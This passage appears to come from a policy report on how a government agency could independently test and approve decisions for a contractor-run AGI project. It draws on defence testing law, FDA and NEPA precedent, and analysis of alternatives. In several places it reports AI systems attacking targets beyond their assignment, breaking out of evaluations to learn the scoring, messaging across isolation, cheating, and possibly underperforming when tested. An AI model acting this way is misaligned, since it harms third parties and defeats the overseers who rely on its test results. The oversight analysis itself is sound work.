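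Congress changed the law in December 2025. According to PolicyRisk's copy of the current statute, *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the secretary of defense must now request enough money for the Director to do the job, and the Director may use staff from federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) to plan tests, analyse data and draft test reports. These changes should restore some expertise, but they also allow the kind of arrangement GAO questioned in 1991, so the office will again need to show what its own people concluded.

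Another change from the same month could matter more to a military AGI project. According to the notes in PolicyRisk's *§4171 Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, defence acquisition programmes "relating to software and covered hardware" that begin after the law took effect may follow a path that exempts them from the initial operational test. On this path, the Director gets unrestricted access to the raw test data, which the government must own, but cannot require a particular test plan or approve tests beforehand. The military services may also use data from the manufacturer's own testing, and must have a process for validating it independently "if needed".

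An AGI system would probably count as software, so under these rules the Director could examine everything the testers recorded but could not require a test that nobody had planned. Congress had a reason to loosen the schedule, because frequent updates make it hard to run one large test before deployment. But it could have done so and still let the Director require particular tests.

### Drug reviewers and the company's raw data

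Sometimes the government cannot run the main test itself. Drug companies design and pay for their own clinical trials, often after discussing the plans with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But when a company applies for approval, it submits data on individual patients, and the FDA's statisticians can repeat the analysis instead of relying on the company's summary. They can check whether a result depends on one hospital or on leaving out certain patients.

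An AGI agency could use this method for tests that are too expensive to repeat. With the full logs, its staff could rescore the operator's results under different rules. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed only in how METR counted cheating, and anybody with the records could have calculated all three. Reanalysis can't answer questions that the operator's tests didn't cover, but it needs far fewer people and computers than new tests.

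The FDA's approval of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, shows that access to raw data is not enough. The manufacturer, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. A later analysis with more data suggested that a high dose had slowed patients' decline in one trial but not in the other, which had the same design. The FDA's statistical reviewer did not think the evidence showed that the drug worked. In November 2020 the agency asked 11 outside advisers whether it could reasonably treat the successful trial as the main evidence of effectiveness. Ten said no and one was uncertain.

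The FDA still approved the drug in June 2021. It used a faster route because it judged that the drug removed amyloid plaque from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. Staff of two House committees investigated the approval and published *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* in December 2022. They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the 12 months from July 2019, and found that the agency had not kept proper records of all its contacts. The FDA had considered ordinary approval for nine months before it switched to the faster route, and it then reviewed the drug under that route for about three weeks.

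The FDA and Biogen had also written a joint briefing document for the outside advisers. The committees' staff considered this inappropriate because the advisers needed the agency's own assessment. The FDA answered that frequent contact with companies is part of its job and that it had based the decision on the data. Both points have some merit. Patients had few other treatments, and officials may overrule a statistician if they have good reasons. But although the agency had the data, the expertise and the legal power to refuse approval, its close work with the company left people doubting whether the decision was its own.

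An AGI agency would be at greater risk of this, since its staff might share a building with the operator's engineers for years. It could separate the staff who help the operator plan its tests from those who analyse the results, and have the analysts finish their assessment before anyone discusses a joint position with the operator. This would be somewhat less efficient, because the analysts would have to learn things the planners already knew.

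### Government testers of AI in 2026

The main US body for testing AI models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small centre in the Commerce Department formerly called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. An operator might easily spend more than that on computing for a single large training run.

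The centre has also lacked stable leadership. The White House asked a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of when he started in April 2026. His replacement left after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since.

In June, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put Executive Order 14409 into effect, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the Hindustan Times article *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre continued to test models internally. Secrecy may be justified for some results, such as a working method for attacking a power grid. But halting all publication also hides results that carry no such risk, so outsiders cannot compare the centre's findings with a developer's claims.

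Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the President might bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but informal reporting is a poor arrangement for an official who needs reliable evidence, because it leaves no record of who asked for a change to the findings.

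The UK's AI Security Institute shows what a better-funded tester can find. It tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber-misuse filters switched off. In a simulated network, the model attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they depended on, without being asked. It completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026).

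OpenAI's test of whether models exceed their authorised scope had given the opposite result, with Astra at 0 percent and Sol at 48 percent. The two results are compatible because the tasks were different and the British figures count completed attacks, which partly reflect Astra's greater skill. Astra may have attempted attacks no more often than Sol but completed more of them. Still, an official who had seen only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that Astra, the newer model, was better behaved, and would not have known to ask why another test gave a different result.

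OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, and the institute published its findings on September 28, although it may have shared them with the company much earlier. For a government's own deployment decision, the official would need such findings before signing.

On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies accept embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside the company. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Embedded evaluators could see unfinished models and raw logs, and could notice a problem weeks before a formal test.

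AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them, as the Associated Press points out. As long as that is true, evaluators embedded in a company have access that government testers lack, but they are not independent. A government that owned the system could give evaluators both access and independence by appointing and paying them itself and giving the operator no power to remove them. It would also have to rotate them, since people who work beside the same engineers for years may come to share their assumptions.

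### Tests that go wrong

A badly set up evaluation can cause harm well beyond a misleading score. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic later temporarily halted its external cyber evaluations.

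Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cyber evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated, and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought the agents had attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI had meant to measure the agents' skill at the tasks it set. The agents revealed a good deal about what they could do, but scores from such a run could not be taken at face value.

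These were two of the most experienced developers in the world, so an agency should not assume that its operator will set up every test correctly. Nor should it assume that independent testers will, since they may know less about the model than the operator does. A mistake would do the most harm in the tests that an official most needs, which are run with safeguards off and powerful tools available.

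Before a dangerous test, people who did not build the test environment should check that it is cut off from real systems and that the model cannot reach the scoring software. Someone should also have authority to stop the test at once. For an AGI project, it would be safest to bring the testers to the government's data centre, because sending them a copy of the model would also put the weights at risk.

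### Research centres as independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists suggests several FFRDCs as assessors under Executive Order 14409, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Because their outside work is limited, they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. They already have secure facilities and contracts with the department.

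According to the proposal, another assessor would add time and expense, but both would be manageable. That is plausible for cyber tests, where these centres have experience, but less certain for a full assessment of an AGI system. A separate proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, argues that the Software Engineering Institute works on defence uses of AI, not on the comprehensive evaluation of frontier models, and that the Commerce Department needs a new centre.

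Recent centres have taken about 18 months to set up after they were first announced, and more than one generation of models could be released and replaced in that time. A small centre with dozens of researchers would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, several times CAISSI's budget. A full-sized one could cost roughly as much as the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

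Expertise may be harder to obtain than money. According to the same proposal, new PhD graduates who join an AI company often earn twice the federal pay cap, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. A research centre can pay more than the civil service and let its scientists publish, and some people would accept a lower salary for the freedom to publish. But the government might classify most AGI work, which would make that freedom worth much less.

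The official also risks replacing dependence on one contractor with dependence on another, and having to choose between their reports without being able to judge either. GAO suspected roughly this situation at the Pentagon's test office. Two reports are still better than one if they disagree, because the official then knows where to look. If they agree, the official cannot easily tell whether both are right or whether the second contractor accepted the first one's assumptions.

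Federal rules partly address this problem by requiring an agency that sponsors a new centre to show that it has enough expertise of its own to evaluate the centre's work. The Federation of American Scientists notes that some existing centres have drifted beyond their original missions, and that critics have questioned how seriously agencies consider alternatives when they renew the contracts. It also notes that the Energy Department faced complaints of micromanagement after it tightened oversight of its laboratories.

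A research centre would not escape political pressure either. The officials who told CAISI to stop publishing could tell a centre the same if it got most of its income from them, and Hegseth ended the test office's contractor support in a week. Civil servants have some protection against dismissal that contractors lack. The weapons law gives its strongest protection to the Director, whose report must reach Congress unaltered.

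An AGI agency should probably have its own small team to choose the tests and interpret the results, with a research centre supplying most of the staff and equipment to run them. Congress could give the head of that team the same legal protections as the Director. If the agency could hire only ten good evaluators, it should put them on that team, because letting a contractor run tests is safer than letting it decide which tests the government needs.

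### Rechecking a sample of 50 results

In the invented case, the agency has no research centre to help it. Its six staff have a total of 60 working days to check 50 results from the operator. They could read all the results quickly, or repeat a random sample of the tests properly.

Suppose that 3 of the 50 results are materially wrong, meaning that a correct result might change the decision, and that repeating a test always reveals the error. If the staff recheck *n* results, the first wrong one escapes with probability (50 − *n*)/50. If it does, the second escapes with probability (49 − *n*)/49, and then the third with probability (48 − *n*)/48. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

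1 − [(50 − *n*) × (49 − *n*) × (48 − *n*)] ÷ (50 × 49 × 48)

For ten results, this is 1 − (40 × 39 × 38) ÷ 117,600, or about 50 percent. The last column of the table is based on six working days per recheck.

| Results rechecked | Chance of finding at least one error | Chance of finding all three | Staff days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | Under 1% | 60 |
| 20 | 79% | 6% | 120 |
| 30 | 94% | 21% | 180 |

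Under the operator's 14-day timetable, the staff can recheck ten results, which gives them an even chance of finding at least one of the three errors. In six weeks they could recheck 30 and would miss all three only about one time in 17. This difference gives the official a specific reason to extend the timetable, which the staff could not easily have found by reading the operator's report.

The staff are much more likely to find one error than to find them all, so they should treat a single error as a warning about the results they have not checked. One wrong result in a sample of ten would suggest about five in the full 50, although a sample that small cannot give a reliable estimate. The agency should decide how it will respond to an error before it starts checking. It might require the operator to repeat all 50 tests under supervision. If the agency waits until it finds an error, the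 operator will have a strong incentive to argue that the error was exceptional.

The table overstates the chance of finding an error, because repeating a test does not always reveal a mistake. If each recheck had an 80 percent chance of catching an error, the chance of finding at least one would fall from 50 to 41 percent for ten results, and from 94 to 86 percent for 30. The chance falls further when there are fewer errors. If only one result is wrong, checking ten will find it 20 percent of the time, and that result might be the most important one.

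For that reason, the staff should not choose every recheck at random. With time for 20 rechecks, they could check the ten most important results and draw the other ten at random from the remaining 40. If rechecking always works, they would find any error in the top ten. If all three errors were among the other 40, their chance of finding at least one would be 59 percent, compared with 79 percent if they drew all 20 at random. This is worthwhile if the staff know which results are most important. They should make the random draw only after the operator has submitted everything, so that the operator cannot take more care over the tests that will be repeated.

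Even rechecking all 50 results would leave some problems untouched:

- The operator may never have run an important test. If none of the 50 asks whether the system can copy itself to another computer, for example, all 50 can be correct and the official will still not know.
- The operator may have run 80 tests and submitted the best 50.
- A test may be too easy, or the testers may have tried too little to draw out a dangerous skill. Anyone who repeats the test in the same way will get the same reassuring result.
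- The model may deliberately underperform whenever it detects a test, in which case it may do so for both teams.

The staff can address the second problem by asking for the logs of every run, including the ones the operator left out. The others require new tests. If a new test also takes six days, the staff could use their 60 days for five rechecks and five new tests. Their chance of finding one of the three errors would fall from 50 to 28 percent, but they would learn five things about the system that the operator had not chosen to measure. Splitting the time this way is probably better if the operator has a good record of accurate reporting, because its mistakes are then more likely to be in what it left out.

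## Putting alternatives before the official that the operator did not write

Better test evidence may show an official that a proposal is riskier than the operator claims, but it does not give the official a better plan to approve. If the only plan is the one for 40,000 users, the official must still accept or refuse it, and in the take-it-or-leave-it model, an operator can gain a lot from that position. Someone other than the operator therefore has to write the alternatives, preferably before the operator says which option it wants.

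Federal agencies already have a procedure for this, called analysis of alternatives. A team compares the effectiveness, cost and risks of several ways to meet a need before the agency commits to one. No widely accepted standard existed, so GAO compiled 24 best practices from the policies of public and private organisations and published them in *DOE and NNSA Project Management* (2014). It later condensed them to 22, which now appear in *Appendix XI* of its *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* (2020). GAO had large purchases such as buildings and weapons in mind but considers the practices suitable for a wide range of choices. The practices are advisory, so an AGI agency would have to adopt them in its own rules or in the operating contract.

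### Writing the options first

GAO divides the work among a customer, who defines the need and will carry out the final decision; a decision-maker, who signs the decision; and a team, which does the daily analysis. In a contractor-run AGI project, the operator would carry out most decisions, so a literal reading of these roles would also let it define the need. The agency should therefore take the customer's role itself.

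The first step is to describe the need without favouring a particular solution. "Open the system to 40,000 users" is a solution. The need behind it might be to cut the time investigators take to search the records in a fraud case from nine days to two. Giving fewer users access might meet that need, as might a read-only system or even ordinary search software. For a scaling decision, the need might be to find a kind of flaw in power-grid software that the present model misses, and a larger training run is only one way to do that.

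The customer then sets the criteria and gives each a weight, with advice from the decision-maker and the team. GAO wants this finished before the analysis starts, because anyone who has seen the scores can pick weights that produce a particular winner. Suppose full release scores 9 out of 10 for usefulness and 4 for safety, while staged release scores 6 and 8. If usefulness has 70 percent of the weight, full release wins by 7.5 to 6.6. With equal weights, staged release wins by 7 to 6.5. The winner changes when the weight on usefulness passes about 57 percent, and a person who knew this could plausibly defend either 50 or 70 percent.

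Next, the team lists a diverse set of options. GAO requires one to represent the status quo and wants written reasons for every option the team drops. For each remaining option, the team estimates the benefits, the main risks and the full cost, giving the cost as a range or with a confidence level. It also tests how much the estimates depend on its assumptions.

GAO allows contractors on the team and relies on a reviewer outside the programme's chain of command to catch bias. That may not be enough if the operator's engineers produce every estimate. The Energy Department adopted a stricter rule. For projects above $50 million, the analysis had to be independent of the contractor that would manage or build the project, according to the department's staff guide, *Analysis of Alternatives*. An AGI agency could apply the same rule to the operator. The agency would still need the operator's data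 and should welcome its suggestions, but should ask for its recommendation only after closing the list of alternatives.

All this takes time. AcqNotes' *Analysis of Alternatives*, a reference page on defence purchasing, explains that the Pentagon's cost assessment director normally writes the instructions for a study and must receive the finished analysis at least 60 days before the meeting that relies on it. The 14-day timetable in the invented case is too short for a similar process. But the need, the criteria and most of the options do not depend on the test results, so agency staff could prepare them while the operator is still testing.

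### Six versions of one building

In 2014, GAO checked the Energy Department against its list of 24 practices. The department's binding requirements met only 1 of them, and the requirements and optional guidance together met 9. GAO also examined three projects at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons.

| Project | Options compared | Practices met, out of 24 | Choice |
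|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium Processing Facility, Tennessee | Six, all versions of a single building | 6 | One of the six |
| Radioactive liquid waste facility, Los Alamos | Two, one based on a design already far over budget | 8 | The other one |
| High-explosives project, Texas | Nine, reduced to five by screening | 11 | Something other than the "originally envisioned" option |

A list of several options can still leave out important alternatives, as the uranium project shows. In 2007, the NNSA chose to put everything in one new building, at an estimated cost of $1.4 billion to $3.5 billion. Rising costs later forced it to reconsider. A team of federal staff and contractors did most of the new analysis in three days in January 2012. All six of its options kept the single building because, project officials told GAO, they were "wedded" to the idea, and none represented the status quo. The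 NNSA approved a version that postponed some of the work, at $4.2 billion to $6.5 billion.

In December 2013, the Pentagon's cost assessment office, which was not part of the project, estimated that this version would cost $9.8 billion, over 50 percent more than the top of the approved range. That month, project officials proposed two smaller buildings instead. By October 2014 the plan was for three, plus upgrades to existing buildings, and the NNSA expected to stay within $6.5 billion. The agency's forecast does not prove that the smaller buildings were cheaper. But the officials gave rising costs and a tight budget as their reasons for considering alternatives to a single building, and both problems already existed in 2012, so they could probably have considered smaller buildings then.

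An AGI operator could make the same mistake, or do it deliberately, by offering an official three options that all deploy the system to 40,000 users and differ only in whether this happens in 14, 21 or 28 days. The official would have no real choice about how many users to include.

The high-explosives team did much better at finding options. It considered nine, wrote a 17-step plan before it started, and rejected the design the agency originally had in mind. But it did not quantify the benefits of any option, and GAO doubted that its analysis was reliable. Three projects are too few to show that following more of the practices leads to better choices.

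The department agreed with GAO's recommendation to adopt the practices. In June 2015 it began requiring analyses of alternatives to follow best practices, and in 2016 it added this requirement to its main order on large projects, the Department of Energy's *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (2010). Yet GAO found that the analysis behind the department's December 2015 choice of a new ventilation system for a nuclear waste site was also unreliable. The team may have started work before the requirement took effect, but the written rule clearly did not fix the problem at once. The department has since issued a new order, the Department of Energy's *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (2026). An agency that wants to copy the rule on independence from the contractor should check the new version before citing the rule as current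 policy.

### How much of an environmental review the applicant may write

Environmental law has dealt with a similar problem for more than 50 years. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970, a federal agency must study the environmental effects of a major project, and the alternatives to it, before approving it. The company seeking approval usually knows the project best and is keen to write the study.

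In *Greene County Planning Board v. Federal Power Commission* (1972), New York's state power authority applied to build a high-voltage line. The commission circulated the authority's environmental report as the draft study and planned to write its own only after the hearings. A federal appeals court held that the commission had abdicated a significant part of its responsibility. The court warned that an applicant's study was likely to rest on self-serving assumptions. The commission therefore had to produce its own study before the hearings, when it could still affect the argument.

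Another appeals court was more lenient in *Sierra Club v. Lynn* (1974), a case about a federally backed new town near San Antonio. The developer and its consultants had contributed heavily to the study. The court accepted it because housing department officials had taken an active and significant part in preparing it and had reviewed and judged it themselves. It would not have accepted the study if they had simply approved what they were given. Under *Lynn*, what officials did with a draft matters more than who wrote it, which is close to OFPP's later position on contractors' drafts.

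The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 amended NEPA to require that agencies have procedures letting a project's sponsor prepare the environmental study under the agency's supervision. The agency must evaluate the study independently and take responsibility for its contents. Mondaq's *DOE Issues New NEPA Procedures Aimed at Streamlining Environmental Reviews* reports that the Energy Department's 2025 procedures accordingly let sponsors help prepare the documents under the department's oversight.

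The 2023 law also requires a reasonable range of alternatives, including taking no action. They must be technically and economically feasible and meet the "purpose and need" of the proposal. But if the sponsor defines the purpose as building its own railway along its own route, only that railway will meet it. GAO's rule against naming a solution in the statement of need addresses the same problem.

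In May 2025, the Supreme Court made agencies' NEPA reviews much harder to challenge. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a proposed railway in Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had faulted the Surface Transportation Board for not studying the effects of separate projects at either end of the line. The justices reversed that decision 8-0, although only five joined the majority opinion. According to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025), that opinion summed up the main principle of judicial review under NEPA in one word, "Deference". Even if an agency has broken the law and must redo its analysis, a court need not cancel the approval in the meantime.

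Lawyers disagree about how new this deference is. Glicksman (2025) writes in the subtitle of *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that deference became a bedrock principle "all of a sudden". A post on Columbia Law School's climate blog leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standards, modified them or announced new ones.

The statute still requires the agency to examine feasible alternatives and to evaluate a sponsor's draft for itself. The first duty is now weaker in practice, because in *Seven County* the Court told judges to defer to agencies on the scope and content of a review. A challenger who argues that the agency should have studied another option will probably lose. The duty to evaluate the draft may have survived better. The case was about which effects the board had to study, not who wrote the study, and a court can defer to an agency's judgement only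 if the agency exercised it. This is an inference from the ruling, and a future court might not accept it.

The White House Council on Environmental Quality used to require outside authors to disclose any financial interest in the outcome, but it rescinded its NEPA regulations in 2025. Individual agencies can still keep such a rule in their own procedures.

NEPA might apply to an AGI project's data centre, but it would not normally govern who may use a model. An AGI agency would have to write the duty of independent evaluation into its contract, or Congress could put it in the law that creates the project. Given *Seven County*, Congress should also say what happens if the agency fails to do this, for instance that the approval lapses until officials have done the evaluation.

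### Real alternatives to the operator's plan

The options below are starting points. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Decision | Option | What the official would approve | What staff would need first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Smaller run | A third of the planned computation | A forecast of the skills that should appear, to compare with the result |
| Scaling | Pauses at set checkpoints | The full run, stopping each time the computation used doubles | Tests short enough to finish during a pause |
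| Scaling | Safeguards first | The full run, once named protections work | A way to verify each protection |
| Scaling | More work on the present model | Further post-training, with no larger model | An estimate of how much of the need this would meet |
| Deployment | Fewer users | 4,000 people instead of 40,000 | A reason for choosing those 4,000 |
| Deployment | Fewer permissions | All 40,000, but the system can only read files | Tests with the reduced permissions |
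| Deployment | Staged release | 500 users, then 5,000, then 40,000, with a new approval each time | Monitoring that would catch a failure while it is small |
| Deployment | Delay | A later date | A question that the extra time would answer |
| Either | Refusal | Carrying on as now | The agency's own estimate of what that would cost |

Small differences in wording can turn some of these alternatives back into the operator's plan. A paused run should stay stopped until an official restarts it. If it restarts automatically unless somebody objects within two days, the official has already approved the full run and will only receive updates on it. A staged release should likewise stay at its current stage until an official approves the next one. A delay needs a purpose, because an official who waits three months without asking for new evidence will face the same choice with more impatient users.

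The agency should make its own estimate of the losses from refusal. The operator gains if those losses look large, and it might count every hour of work that users would have to keep doing by hand but leave out the months it would take to train them to use the system.

Many of these options can be combined, but GAO wants the final alternatives to be mutually exclusive. The team should therefore assemble the options into complete packages, such as a release to 4,000 users with read-only access. The Los Alamos team identified 37 options for parts of the waste facility but combined them into only two packages. Four or five packages would be better for most decisions, and a busy official could still read about all of them.

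### What it costs to leave out staged release

In the invented case, full release has a benefit of 100 units, staged release 70 and delay 50. Refusal is worth 0. A serious failure causes a loss of 1,000 units, or 100 if it happens during a staged release and somebody catches it early. The operator puts the chance of a serious failure at 1 percent for full or staged release and 0.2 percent after a delay, because more testing would remove most of the risk. Independent testers put it at 5 percent for full or staged release and 1 percent after a delay.

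Each option's net value is its benefit minus the chance of failure times the loss if it fails. With the operator's figures, full release is worth 100 − (0.01 × 1,000) = 90.

| Option | Benefit | Cost of failure | Net value, operator's risks | Net value, independent risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | 1,000 | 90 | 50 |
| Staged release | 70 | 100 | 69 | 65 |
| Delay | 50 | 1,000 | 48 | 40 |

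The operator's risk estimates favour full release and the independent estimates favour staged release. The two options are equal when 100 − 1,000*p* = 70 − 100*p*, where *p* is the chance of failure, so staged release is better once the risk exceeds about 3.3 percent. The official therefore needs to know only whether the risk is above or below 3.3 percent, since a risk of 5 percent leads to the same choice as a risk of 6 percent. The testers' estimates need to be only precise enough to show which side of the threshold the risk is on.

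Now suppose that the operator's memo leaves out staged release. An official who has the correct risks from independent tests will compare 50 for full release with 40 for delay and choose full release. The agency has paid to learn that the risk is five times higher than the operator claimed, but the official makes the same decision that the operator's figures would have produced.

| | Official uses the operator's risks | Official uses the independent risks |
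|---|---|---|
| Memo leaves out staged release | Full release, really worth 50 | Full release, worth 50 |
| Memo includes staged release | Full release, really worth 50 | Staged release, worth 65 |

Adding the missing option does not help by itself either. The official gains the extra 15 units only with both the option and the correct risk figures. If delay always has a fifth of the risk of full release, as it does here, the shorter memo will mislead the official whenever the risk of full release is between 3.3 and 6.25 percent. Above 6.25 percent, even an official with the shorter memo would choose delay, although staged release would still be better.

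These results assume that a staged release always catches a failure early. If it catches only some, and the rest cause the full loss of 1,000 units, then at a 5 percent risk staged release is better than full release only if it catches more than two failures in three. GAO wants teams to test this kind of assumption. The official can then ask whether the monitoring is good enough. The stages would not serve their purpose if a system behaved well with 500 users and then failed with 40,000.

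The testers might also be unsure of the risk and put it anywhere from 2 to 10 percent. At 2 percent, full release is worth 80 and staged release 68, so an official who chose staged release would lose 12 units. At 10 percent, full release is worth nothing and staged release 60. Many officials would accept a possible loss of 12 to avoid a possible loss of 60, especially if they could widen the release later. For an AGI system, the worst failures might do far more than 1,000 units of harm and be impossible to reverse, which would strengthen the case for staged release or for waiting.

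### Officials who lack the knowledge to invent options

An operator could object that agency staff don't understand the system well enough to design alternatives, and that amateur options would waste everybody's time. This is partly right, because staff who have never trained a model are unlikely to think of a new safeguard, or to know that a certain permission is harmless unless combined with another.

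But most of the options above only involve doing less of something, or doing the same thing later. An official can ask what would happen with 4,000 users without understanding neural networks. The uranium project's officials themselves proposed smaller buildings once the high estimate had made the original plan look unaffordable. In January 2014 the NNSA's head also asked experts from outside the project for a review, and by April they had recommended a similar plan. Knowing what senior managers had already approved may have influenced them, but the review took only about three months.

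The official can get help in the same way. GAO suggests that a decision-maker form a committee, independent of the analysis, whose members have the technical expertise or broad knowledge the decision-maker lacks. The committee could also ask the operator's engineers individually which other plans they considered, since some of them probably argued for a narrower release before the company settled on its position.

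Estimating what the options would require is harder than thinking of them. The operator has the data and little reason to make a plan it dislikes look easy. If it claims that restricting permissions would take three months, the agency should ask for the list of tasks behind that figure and have an outside engineer review it. The Pentagon's estimate for the uranium building suggests that outsiders can do this usefully without having designed the project.

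If agency staff cannot produce one workable alternative, even with help, the arrangement would fail GAO's 1981 test. The agency would then have a stronger reason to hire people or slow down than to accept the operator's plan.

### Options that nobody means

Requiring several options encourages people to add bad ones. The Los Alamos waste project may be an example. One of its two alternatives came from a design whose costs had already risen so much that the agency had to start again. GAO therefore thought the team was unlikely to choose it and might have had its solution in mind from the start. An operator could do the same by putting its plan between an obviously reckless release and an outright ban.

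Requiring more options would not help, since the uranium team already had six. Screening helps more if the team rejects unworkable options early and records why. The most useful check is to ask what would have to be true for each option to be the best.

Delay belongs on the list because it is a serious option if the official doubts both the system and the monitoring. In the invented case, a staged release is worth more than delay at every level of risk if it always catches failures early. But if the risk of failure is 8 percent (1.6 percent after a delay) and a staged release would catch only half of the failures, delay is worth 34, staged release 26 and full release 20.

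Next to each option, staff could write the conditions under which it would be chosen, and drop any option for which they cannot find plausible conditions. They should keep refusal even if it has no chance of being chosen, because without it the official cannot tell whether the best option on the list is better than doing nothing.

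## Writing a record that shows what the official decided and why

An official who had good evidence and several workable options could still leave a file that looks like a formality. GAO could not tell from EPA's Superfund files whether officials had corrected the contractor's work early or had never been able to judge it. A good decision record would answer that question for an auditor who never met anyone involved. It should contain:

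- the question, in the official's own words and preferably written before the operator's recommendation arrived;
- the options, including refusal, with the name of whoever wrote each one;
- the evidence for each important claim, with its source, its date and the version of the model that the testers used;
- any disagreements, and the official's answer to them;
- what changed between the operator's proposal and the approval, and who asked for each change;
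- the official's reasons;
- the conditions attached to the approval;
- the findings that would make the official reverse it.

Busy officials are probably most likely to leave out the last item. Without it, an approval tends to continue by default, as several of Homeland Security's contracts did after the emergency that justified them had passed.

### Marking who wrote what

Federal contracting guidance already calls for part of this record. For all but the smaller service contracts, OFPP's 2011 policy letter requires the agency head or a designated official to confirm in writing, in the contract file, that the agency will be able to manage the contractor. For work closely associated with inherently governmental functions, the supporting analysis should show that the agency can limit the contractor's discretion, deal with conflicts of interest and identify which work products are the contractor's.

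Because the agency completes this analysis before the award, it shows only that the agency expected to stay in control. Each major decision needs its own record to show whether the agency actually stayed in control.

Under a checklist in the policy letter, agencies are to identify contractors' work whenever Congress, the public or other outsiders might mistake it for the government's. By that rule, the Pentagon's test office should have named the contractor whose report on close air support it sent to Congress almost unchanged. But the rule might not cover a memo that only the deciding official reads, because no outsider would be confused. An AGI agency should mark authorship in its internal papers too.

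Labelling passages by author is harder when agency staff edit the operator's draft, as they often will. If they change 30 words of a 600-word passage, labelling it "agency" would be misleading. The label should name whoever wrote the first draft and whoever revised it, and the file should keep both versions. An official who agrees with the operator's analysis should quote it under the operator's name, because rewording it would make agreement look like independent work.

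### Keeping raw results, model versions and logs

If only the operator holds the raw evidence, the file can include only what the operator chose to report. Agency staff can still check the results after the contract ends and the operator's engineers have left if the government holds the logs.

The file should identify the version that the testers examined by its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anybody alters them. If the hash of the deployed model differs from the one on the test results, the official approved a system that nobody tested. The file should also record the permissions, tools and memory settings, which the hash does not cover.

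Federal records law helps by requiring contracts to specify that the government owns, and will receive, all records necessary for "adequate and proper documentation" of activities a contractor operates for an agency (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012). The next paragraph of the rule, reproduced by FindLaw, requires electronic records and background data specified for delivery to come with enough technical documentation for the agency to understand them. Model contract language in the National Archives' *Federal Records Management* extends this to metadata and makes the contractor share responsibility for preventing unauthorised destruction of records.

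The Energy Department has stronger terms for the sites that contractors run for it. Its standard clause, *Access to and Ownership of Records* (2024), makes all records that the contractor acquires or generates under the contract government property, except for listed categories. The department's instructions to contracting officers, which have the same title, preserve the government's right to inspect, copy and audit the records that a contractor still owns. Under the department's *Acquisition Guide* (2006), government records can include the backup data used to create a deliverable, a description that would fit an operator's test logs.

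An operator could still argue that a summary is "adequate" documentation, or that its test software is a commercial product outside the contract. An AGI agency should settle these points before signing, with terms such as the following:

- The government owns the records of every test, including failed, abandoned and unreported runs.
- The operator's systems copy each log to government storage while the test is running.
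- Each log comes with the model's hash, the settings and the scoring rules.
- The government may share the records with independent testers or a replacement operator, and may run the operator's test software to check its results.
- The operator may not alter or delete the originals.

Automatic copying is probably the most useful of these terms. An agency that owns logs on the operator's computers still has to ask for them, and it can't ask for the logs of a test it doesn't know about. Some of the copies would have to be kept in classified storage, because the logs may contain working attack methods.

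### Writing down dissent

Written dissent needs a procedure, because engineers may otherwise keep serious doubts to themselves or raise them with somebody who cannot act. NASA's *Dissenting Opinions* acknowledges mishaps in which decision-makers never heard technically sound objections. The agency now has a process called Formal Dissent. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines it as a substantive disagreement with a decision that a person judges is not in NASA's best interests and is important enough for higher management to review promptly. In outline, it works as follows:

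1. An engineer who disagrees with a decision first discusses it with the people responsible. Most disagreements should end here. An older briefing, NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, excludes cases where the engineer would have done it differently but "can live with it".
2. If the disagreement continues, the engineer can ask for a formal review. The older briefing sets three conditions: the objection has a sound rationale, it is important enough for higher management, and the engineer specifically asks NASA to record and resolve it.
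3. If there is time, the two sides write up the issue together, stating the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations.
4. A technical authority guides the dissent through the process. NASA has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health.
5. A manager at the next level decides, and the written decision becomes part of the project's record.
6. An engineer who still disagrees can appeal to successive levels of management, as far as the head of NASA.

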